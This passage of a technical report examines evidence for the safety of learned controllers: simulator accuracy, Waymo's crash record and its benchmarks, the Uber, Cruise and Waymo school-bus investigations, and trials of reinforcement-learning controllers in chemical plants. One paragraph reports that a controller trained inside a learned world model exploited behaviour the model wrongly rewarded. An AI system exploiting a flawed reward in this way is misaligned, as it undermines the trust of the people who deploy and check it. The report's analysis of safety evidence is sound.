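If the simulated failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the simulator misses a real failure in 1 situation in 1,000, the bound on the real failure rate is about 1 in 990. Almost all of that comes from the simulator's errors, so another million simulated runs would not improve it. Showing with 95% confidence that the simulator misses failures in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations would take 3,000 real runs, each repeated in simulation, with no missed failures.

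Developers can learn more from each real run by comparing measurements with the simulator's predictions instead of comparing only outcomes. A braking test gives a stopping distance to compare with the simulated one even if nothing goes wrong. A few instrumented tests could reveal the kind of late brake response that undermined Alan and colleagues' safety filter on a real truck. These comparisons support the simulator only under the conditions tested, so one that matches measurements from a dry track may still be inaccurate on ice. For this reason, a proposed change to the UN rules, summarized in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

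Simulated sensors need a separate comparison with real ones. A simulator that gives the controller exact positions leaves out missed detections, false detections and delays. Adding random errors, as in the truck test, is an improvement, but developers still have to compare those errors with recorded ones, including errors that persist or affect several sensors at once.

Other road users are harder still to simulate. Simulated drivers who copy ordinary traffic may crash too rarely or in the wrong ways, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain few dangerous moments. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes to correct this by giving simulated drivers human errors, each with its own probability. Suppose inattention causes two rear-end crashes per million kilometres in the simulation, but crash statistics show six. The software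 would make inattention about three times as frequent. But inattention also causes other types of crash, so the software adjusts the probabilities of all the errors together to bring the simulated crash rates as close as possible to the real ones. It repeats the adjustment because crashes increase in proportion to errors only over a small range.

A simulation can match crash totals without its simulated drivers behaving realistically, because different mixtures of errors can produce the same number of crashes. A controller might cope well with one mixture and badly with another. Crash statistics also mostly describe how people drive around other people, and people may react differently to a car that brakes earlier or waits longer than they expect.

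Some developers now replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would happen after each command. Wan and colleagues describe the crucial property as outcome preservation, meaning that a generated run succeeds or fails as the real one would. Without it, generated runs can show a robot succeeding where it would really have failed. In one of the systems they survey, GigaWorld-1, people rate generated runs for task success and realism, and a second model learns to imitate the ratings. In another, VeoEval, a person judges every run. A person can notice a visible error, such as a cup passing through a table, but can't tell from the video that the real cup would have slipped because it was wet.

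Training a controller inside a learned model makes such errors more dangerous, because training reinforces any behaviour the model wrongly rewards. This happened with one of the methods in the Siemens cart experiments. Developers therefore need to test the final controller outside the model it was trained in.

### Does a readable controller make the search easier?

A falsification tool can work without access to the controller's internals. Warner and colleagues found collisions while treating the truck's planner as a black box. But reading a controller can help an engineer decide what to test first. An engineer who saw the racing program's large derivative gain, for example, would start with noise in the engine-speed sensor. If a program is short, a tester can also read it to check that the tests reach every branch.

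The closest experimental evidence concerns readable inputs. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a language model only numbered inputs and scores for the speed requirement, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations to find a failure and found none in one run of ten. When they added the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it found a failure in every run, after an average of 1.4 simulations. But for one requirement on a line of cars, adding names reduced the number of successful runs from ten to five. With a stronger model and the fullest prompt, the method found a failure of a neural network that positions a magnet in only one run of ten, while random inputs exposed one in all ten.

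Engineers' knowledge also had mixed effects in the competition. ATheNA's developers studied each system and wrote hints for the search, such as favouring high throttle and low brake. In the format that allowed more freedom over the inputs, the hinted search found a violation of one gear requirement in five of ten runs, compared with one for random inputs. To violate a limit on engine speed, it needed 179 simulations on average, while random inputs needed eight. The tools also use different search algorithms, so the hints may not have caused the slower result. None of these experiments compared a readable controller with an unreadable one.

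Readability probably helps more after the search has found a failure. To find out why the truck collided, Warner and colleagues had to look for statistical patterns in 300 failures. The three strongest patterns accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. If the controller is a short program, an engineer can replay a single failure and see which line produced the bad command. If the command was reasonable for the position that the sensors reported, the engineer knows to look at the sensors instead.

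## Driving records and crash investigations

Driving on public roads tests the controller, the sensors, any guard and the people who support the car together, without relying on a simulator's physics or its model of other drivers. But deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before a record with no deaths is much evidence of safety.

### The distance needed for a claim about deaths

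In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show that its death rate is no higher than the US average. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

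This distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two more realistic goals, again with 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
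| Have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because precision improves only with the square root of the number of events. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96, recorded deaths. The distance needed for the third goal grows as the fleet gets closer to human performance. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles.

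Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. The largest driverless fleet has since driven far enough to support claims about injuries, though not yet about deaths.

### Waymo's record up to June 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

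| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| anyone was reported injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| a pedestrian was injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The top row is the least certain. Waymo includes a crash there only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

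The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected, but their 88 front-to-rear crashes were only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind.

The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if no one was killed over that distance. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

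The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles through 2024. They read the incident reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Including doubtful cases, 64 Waymo crashes met this standard. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times that of human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

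None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is almost no evidence about deaths. Human drivers in those areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of none.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The two studies found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but calculated it from very different crash rates. The table shows injury crashes per million miles.

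| Area | Humans, according to Waymo | Waymo cars, according to Waymo | Humans, according to Teoh and colleagues | Waymo cars, according to Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 1.27 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 1.73 | 0.39 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0 |
| All areas studied | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 0.28 |

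Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes, but Teoh and colleagues leave out incidents that people would probably not have reported, such as one in which someone complained of pain but left the scene.

Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes are never reported to police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. Teoh and colleagues use police reports without correcting for unreported crashes, and they cover whole urban areas. The choice of area probably explains most of the fivefold difference in San Francisco.

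Comparing Waymo's count of its own crashes with the lower human rates shrinks the overall reduction from 82% to 55%, and the reduction in San Francisco from 90% to 47%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because only Waymo's count includes the minor injuries that go unreported in human crashes. Removing only the correction for unreported crashes gives an overall reduction of 74%. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in every comparison, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

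Both studies exclude freeways, but the mix of roads still differs. Of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Severe crashes are less likely on slow streets, but busy streets produce more crashes per mile, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Waymo's adjustment for location corrects part of this problem but doesn't account for the time of day, and its cities have no appreciable snow. The record therefore supports claims about surface streets in these cities but is much weaker evidence about freeways or winter driving.

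The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a fleet safe. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter standard, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

The age of its cars explains little of Waymo's lower rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers and 90% less frequent than for people driving the latest generation of cars.

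### Empty cars and reports written by companies

Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk when they crash. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using crashes that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers' crashes. When driverless cars carried passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers.

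Waymo replies that airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply, since empty cars cannot explain the drop in airbag deployments. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to crashes may be a real benefit, unless the taxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

Another objection is that the company gains from a good result. Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, and peer-reviewed papers describe its methods. Independent researchers can repeat the calculation, but they still depend on Waymo for the mileage and the written accounts of the crashes. Jang's work shows how those accounts can influence a reader. He used a language model to determine from the companies' descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless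 car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answer matched in only seven of them.

Jang instead used the recorded points of contact and found that, in serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that publish none, but it can't show how often their cars crash. Nobody can calculate comparable rates for most other fleets, and Waymo's record is not evidence that those fleets are safe.

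### Do old miles count for new software?

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software. The company says it does this because recent miles make up most of the total and dividing the record would make each part less informative. Researchers also pool different manufacturers' products when they measure the effect of a technology such as automatic emergency braking.

Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what the next release will do. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, explains that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

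Miles driven on earlier software versions cannot reveal a fault introduced by a later one. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then made cars drive past stopped school buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.

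A release can build up its own driving record, but only after the public has started to use it. Waymo's total mileage rose by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or just under 4 million a week. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths at 0.21 per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a release would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better, and the fleet would drive that far in around four weeks. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take about 70 weeks, and the company would replace the release less than halfway through.

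### Combining earlier evidence with clean miles

Strigini also points out that the long distances are needed when accident-free miles are the only evidence. Bayesian methods start from a probability based on other evidence, such as proofs, simulations and guards, and update it as the fleet drives.

Suppose that a fleet's death rate is either 0.1 or 2 per 100 million miles. After m hundred million miles without a death,

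odds of the high rate = starting odds × e^(−1.9m)

because 1.9 is the difference between the two rates. An assessor who begins by considering both rates equally likely needs about 155 million clean miles to bring the probability of the high rate down to 5%. If other evidence has already reduced that probability to 10%, about 39 million miles are enough.

The saving of 116 million miles comes entirely from the starting probability, so that probability needs justification. An assessor who trusted an inaccurate simulator would accept the fleet too early. Real assessments must also consider more than two possible rates, and the result can depend on how the assessor distributes the probability among them.

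By the same reasoning, an assessor can treat an older software version's record as evidence about the parts that stayed the same, but not about whether the update introduced a fault. If one release in 20 introduces a serious fault, a new release starts with a 5% chance of having one, however good its predecessor was. Tests of the changes and miles driven on the new version can both reduce that figure.

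### The Uber crash in Tempe

An investigation reconstructs a single event in detail. One well-documented case can prove that a fault exists, but it shows little about how often the fault causes harm. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end the programmes of the companies involved.

The first happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019. It describes this sequence:

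1. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact.
2. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path.
3. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. A rule intended to prevent reactions to false alarms then delayed braking for one second.
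4. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone and reacted too late.

Uber lacked evidence that the car could handle pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the NTSB found that the design had not accounted for them. Uber also relied on safety drivers without adequately checking that they were watching the road. It had switched off another possible safeguard, the car manufacturer's automatic emergency braking, during automated driving.

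A readable controller would have helped with part of this. The one-second delay and the rule for discarding earlier movements were explicit design choices, so a reviewer who read them could have asked what happens if the alarm is real or if the classification keeps changing. But the reviewer would have needed tests with real sensors to learn how the perception software would classify a person with a bicycle at night, because the driving rules don't contain that information.

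### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month and recalled 950 cars in November.

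The missing evidence was about what the car does after a collision. Many tests end at the first impact because they are meant to show whether the car can avoid it. A falsification search that scores each run by the distance to the nearest road user would not cover the seconds after impact, which mattered in this case.

The rule "After a minor collision, pull over to the side of the road" is easy to read and looks sensible. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to ask how the car knows that nobody is underneath it. In a readable program, the reviewer could look for a check for this before the car moves, and would notice if it was missing. But the program's text would not show that the software could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact.

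The case also supports the objection to reports written by companies. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports of the crash left out the dragging. A researcher who relied on those reports would have counted a collision but missed the most serious failure.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly failed to do so. NHTSA describes a case in Atlanta where the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to students getting off.

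NHTSA's recall report gives Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

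The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

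Because nobody was hit, the fault did not appear in the crash statistics. The school district in Austin, Texas, noticed it because cameras on its buses recorded passing cars. A week after the correction was complete, NHTSA emailed Waymo, cited 19 documented incidents in the city, and asked whether the company would stop driving while students travel to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

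Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents by January, some of them after the recall. One of these had a cause other than the fault in the August release. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles driven by people also passed the bus.

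The human drivers' behaviour matters when comparing rates, but it does not excuse the fault. An investigator can establish that an answer was wrong and that the car acted on it without knowing how often people make the same mistake. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March, and notes that opening an inquiry is not a finding against the company.

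Before these incidents, Waymo lacked two kinds of evidence. The first was a test of the August release, in recorded or simulated encounters with school buses, that covered the whole time the bus was stopped. The release would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped. The second was data on how often remote assistants give wrong answers about a bus's signals, and on what the car does when its own camera images contradict those answers.

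If the driving rules had been a short program that a reviewer could read, comparing the old and new versions would have shown no change to the rule about blocking other vehicles, because the change was in the predictions that the rule used. But the reviewer might have noticed earlier that the rule requiring the car to stay still for a school bus could conflict with the rule requiring it to get out of a school bus's way. Neither rule had clear priority until the correction.

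A reader of a readable program would also have seen the remote assistant's role, in a line that lets the car proceed after a single "No". Like the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor, this dependence is easy to spot in the text, but finding out how often the assistants are wrong requires records of their answers.

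## Field trials and protection layers in industrial plants

Most hazardous industrial plants have a safety system, separate from the controller, that shuts the process down if it gets too close to a dangerous state. A driverless car depends largely on its own controller to stay safe. Companies can therefore try learned controllers on real plant equipment with less knowledge of how the controllers might fail than a car would require.

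### Where learned controllers run in a plant

A learned controller can do three jobs in a plant:

- tune PID loops by choosing their gains
- set the targets that PID loops then hold, such as a reactor temperature
- move valves directly

Bloor and colleagues place target-setting in a layer above the PID loops, where a learned controller can respond to electricity prices and demand as well as to the process. The learned equation for the simulated polymerization reactor set targets for PID loops in this way, but a controller that moves valves directly has no PID loop beneath it.

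### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented trial tested a controller that moves valves directly, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa (2022) supplied the controller and trained it by reinforcement learning. The controller runs part of a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points.

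Operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance. PID control and more advanced model-based control had both failed at this task. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article, quotes an ENEOS manager as saying that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well.

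The two companies introduced the controller in stages:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller in it.
2. They compared its decisions with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its commands.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
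4. The controller then moved the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous actions, stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off.

The controller ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or a substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40°C, it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to the ENEOS manager, it has run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

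The companies considered interpretability in this trial, but they judged the controller's behaviour rather than its text. If the engineers found that behaviour hard to explain, they went back to training. Even so, staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

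Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether this record comes from a single controller. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The staff interview describes a new, more stable version that went into use after the shutdown, in April 2022. The 35-day record and the later years therefore probably come from different versions.

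### Other plants and buildings

Companies have reported several other deployments since 2022.

| Site | What the system controls | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two commercial buildings | Cooling equipment | Live experiments, published 2022 | 9% and 13% less energy |
| ENEOS refinery, Kawasaki | Butadiene extraction | Since January 2023 | More economical and efficient than manual operation |
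| ENEOS refinery, Kawasaki | Crude oil distillation | Since January 2024 | More economical, stable and efficient than manual operation |
| Aramco gas plant, Fadhili | Removal of acid gases from natural gas | Announced October 2025 | 10% to 15% less steam and amine, about 5% less power |

The building experiments come from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. Their controller predicts the effect of each possible action. It then picks the action expected to use the least energy from those predicted to meet the limits with a margin for error. If no action qualifies, the building's existing controller takes over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the limits hold only if the prediction model is right.

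The cooling work grew out of an earlier Google project to cool its data centres. People often cite that project as an example of reinforcement learning in industry, but the survey does not count it as one, for lack of a public primary source. Google may instead have used predictive control, which calculates each action from a model of the equipment.

ENEOS developed both refinery systems with the Japanese company Preferred Networks. It announced the butadiene system in ENEOS (2023) and the crude oil system in ENEOS (2024). The crude oil unit is more demanding. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists 24 main operating factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor for it.

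Several learned controllers work together at the Fadhili plant. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply (Yokogawa, 2025). The company calls the results initial and says the evaluation is unfinished.

These trials measure performance more than safety. Steam use and product quality change from hour to hour, so a few weeks of data can reveal an improvement. Dangerous failures should be rare, and by the 3/n rule, 840 hours without one can only support an upper bound of one failure per 280 hours. Four years without one support a bound of about one per 11,700 hours, if the controller ran continuously and never changed.

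The safety system was also active throughout, so if a learned controller had pushed the column towards danger, the result would probably have been a shutdown rather than an accident. Counts of shutdowns and near-shutdowns would therefore be better safety evidence than the absence of accidents, but the accounts of the Yokkaichi trial do not include them. All the results in the table come from companies that built or use the systems.

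### The control system and the safety system

In a process plant, the basic control system keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. A second system, the safety instrumented system, acts only when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It then trips the process, meaning that it forces a shutdown or another safe state.

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) illustrates the safety system with a pressure vessel. Sensors measure the pressure, a programmable safety controller applies a simple if-then rule, and a shutdown valve closes. Each of these functions has its own safety integrity level (SIL).

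IEC 61511 applies the general rules of IEC 61508 to process plants. Its first edition (IEC, 2003) requires the basic control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the company also builds the control system to the safety standard. After a trip, the process must normally stay in its safe state until somebody resets the system. The plant must normally also have a manual means of tripping the process, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the safety controller.

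Companies could in principle put a learned component inside the safety system, though Myklebust and colleagues expect this only in rare cases. They note that existing functional safety standards do not cover the extra steps such a component would need, such as preparing data, watching for changes in the inputs and deciding when to retrain. Koelemij argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that AI may optimise a process but must never change trip settings or shutdown logic.

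### Once in 100,000 hours

The separation does not make the control system irrelevant to safety, because a control failure is often what makes a trip necessary. How often should an analyst assume that this happens? The IEC's rule is that nobody may assume a dangerous failure rate below 0.00001 per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours, for a basic control system that does not meet the safety standard. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives the same limit in its guidance. Over a year of 8,766 hours, this comes to

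0.00001 × 8,766 ≈ 0.088 failures

or about one in 11 years. Many companies round it up to 0.1 a year.

Ed Marszal, who has helped to develop the standard, said on the podcast of his consultancy, Kenexis, that he considers the figure very pessimistic for ordinary control loops. It implies about ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops, which is more than he would expect. But he still defends the rule. One failure in 100,000 hours is where SIL 1 begins for a continuously operating function, so he argues that a company claiming a lower failure rate is claiming to have a SIL 1 controller and should have to build it as one. He adds that companies control changes to ordinary loops less strictly than changes to safety systems, which makes human error more likely.

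The rule treats a learned controller like any other basic control system. A developer who believes a learned controller fails only once in a century cannot claim that failure rate without designing, testing and maintaining the controller under the safety standard.

However, the rule only limits how optimistic an analyst may be; it does not establish that a particular controller fails as rarely as once in 100,000 hours. HSE expects companies to support the rate they use with operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data. Decades of such data exist for PID loops. A single learned controller would need to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure to support the figure from its own record with 95% confidence. The customary 0.1 failures a year may therefore overstate the failure rate of a PID loop and understate that of a learned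 controller.

### From a control failure to an accident

Layers-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen by following it from its cause through each safeguard. Suppose that a control failure leaves the steam valve of a distillation column open, and the pressure rises. Two safeguards stand between this failure and a burst column:

- a trip, with its own pressure sensor and shut-off valve, that fails on 1 demand in 100
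- a mechanical relief valve, which opens at a higher pressure and also fails on 1 demand in 100

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to act. The accident happens only if the control system and both safeguards fail:

0.088 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000088 accidents a year

That is one accident in about 114,000 years. If the company accepts at most one in 100,000 years, the column passes by a small margin. A full analysis would add other causes of high pressure, such as an operator's mistake during start-up.

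Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. The IEC therefore requires an assessment of common causes of failure. For example, a substance that clogs the relief valve might also clog the pipe leading to the trip's sensor.

The basic control system can also count as a safeguard, but under the current edition of IEC 61511 it can reduce the estimated accident frequency by a factor of at most 10. In another episode, Kenexis describes a furnace that heats a liquid flowing through a tube. If the flow stops, the tube can overheat and burst. A trip would put out the flame, but purging and relighting the furnace takes a long time and can spoil the product. Some companies therefore have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum first, and delay the trip.

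The control system should not receive this credit if its own failure stopped the flow. HSE's guidance is stricter. It treats a control failure as part of the cause of an accident and does not credit the control system with reducing the risk. Under either approach, a developer could not use a learned controller's ability to recover from disturbances to justify removing a trip.

Operators can also be a safeguard. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action on 1 demand in 10, or 1 in 100 at best when design and training are exceptionally careful. At Yokkaichi, switching off the learned controller returns the two valves to manual control, because PID control could not do the job. Operators who have not regularly adjusted those valves for four years may do it less well, so the plant would need to keep them in practice to rely on this fallback.

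### How a learned controller could change the result

The calculation represents the controller only by its failure rate, 0.088 failures a year. A learned controller can fail at a different rate or weaken the safeguards that follow it. The table applies three such changes to the column, one at a time.

| Situation | Demands on the trip per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.088 | 114,000 years |
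| Normal pressure moves closer to the trip limit | 0.37 | 27,000 years |
| Controller fails dangerously once a year | 1 | 10,000 years |
| Controller and trip share a sensor | 0.088 | 10,500 years |

All three changes break the company's limit of one accident in 100,000 years.

Learned controllers often save energy or raise output by running closer to a limit than operators did. Suppose the column's highest pressure in each hour is independent and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 bar. If the trip limit is 5 bar above the average, ordinary variation reaches it about once in 400 years. Raising the average by 1 bar increases this to about once in 3.6 years, which adds 0.28 demands a year to the 0.088 from control failures.

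A learned controller that also steadies the process could cancel this effect. If the standard deviation falls to 0.8 bar, the limit is again five standard deviations away, and ordinary variation reaches it once in 400 years as before. This could happen in practice, since the Yokkaichi staff hope to hold the column's level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. But the normal distribution does not describe pump failures or blocked pipes, and the smaller margin leaves less time to respond to them.

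Koelemij warns that a manipulated controller could erode margins gradually, through changes that each look plausible. Engineers can prevent this unnoticed erosion by giving the controller limits that it cannot change.

If the learned controller makes one dangerous mistake a year, the trip and the relief valve still prevent most accidents, but the column bursts ten times as often as the company accepts. The trip would also need more frequent testing because it would be used more often. HSE's rule of thumb is to test a rarely used trip at intervals about a tenth as long as the time between demands. The interval would therefore shrink from roughly a year, with one demand in 11 years, to about five weeks, with one demand a year.

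A plant can detect this problem long before an accident by comparing the actual number of demands with the number assumed in the analysis, as the IEC requires. At 0.088 demands a year, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4%. Two demands soon after a learned controller takes over would therefore be good reason to switch it off and investigate.

Suppose the controller and the trip use the same pressure sensor, and one in ten control failures happens because this sensor sticks at a low reading. In those cases the controller adds steam and the trip does not activate, leaving only the relief valve to prevent an accident. Sharing the sensor raises the accident frequency about elevenfold. The IEC allows such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

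Learned controllers are more likely to share a sensor with the trip by accident because they can use so many measurements. A developer with access to 930 sensors might include the trip's sensor because it improves predictions. A reviewer would notice this in a short PID program and could also find it in a list of a network's inputs, but the list doesn't show how strongly the network relies on the shared sensor. A network that uses several related measurements might tolerate one stuck sensor better than a PID loop would, but the developers would have to test this.

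A retrained controller may have a different failure rate, operate closer to the limits or use different sensors. Marszal says that companies generally do not have to follow formal change procedures for a basic control loop. A learned controller could therefore change substantially without anyone reopening the safety analysis. Plants can guard against this by treating each new version as a plant modification and keeping the old one available. The Yokkaichi staff plan to return to their current model if the next one does not work.

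Plant designers choose trips by asking what could go wrong, such as a valve sticking open. The Yokkaichi controller moves two valves at once, sometimes in ways that staff say no human would think of. An unusual combination of valve positions could create a hazard that no existing trip detects and that the layers-of-protection calculation would not include. Before a learned controller takes over several valves, the company should therefore repeat the hazard study for combinations of commands as well as single failures. HSE's guidance, written when parts of IEC 61508 were still in draft, advised treating any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and assessing its risks accordingly.

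### Stopping a plant and stopping a vehicle

Protection layers work well on a distillation column because a simple device can bring the column to a safe state. The trip removes the source of heat by closing the steam valve, based only on a pressure reading, and the relief valve works without software.

Some processes are harder to stop. A reaction that gives off heat can run away if it loses its cooling or stirring, so a shutdown that cuts the power could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. HSE notes that such reactions may need protection throughout, such as emergency cooling or a chemical that slows the reaction, and that the power and other supplies this protection depends on must be reliable. But designers can usually work out in advance the right emergency action for each stage.

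Stopping a car can be dangerous, for example on a motorway, and choosing a safer action may require much of the same perception that the learned controller uses. Cars also have no equivalent of a relief valve to prevent a collision, although seat belts and airbags reduce the harm.

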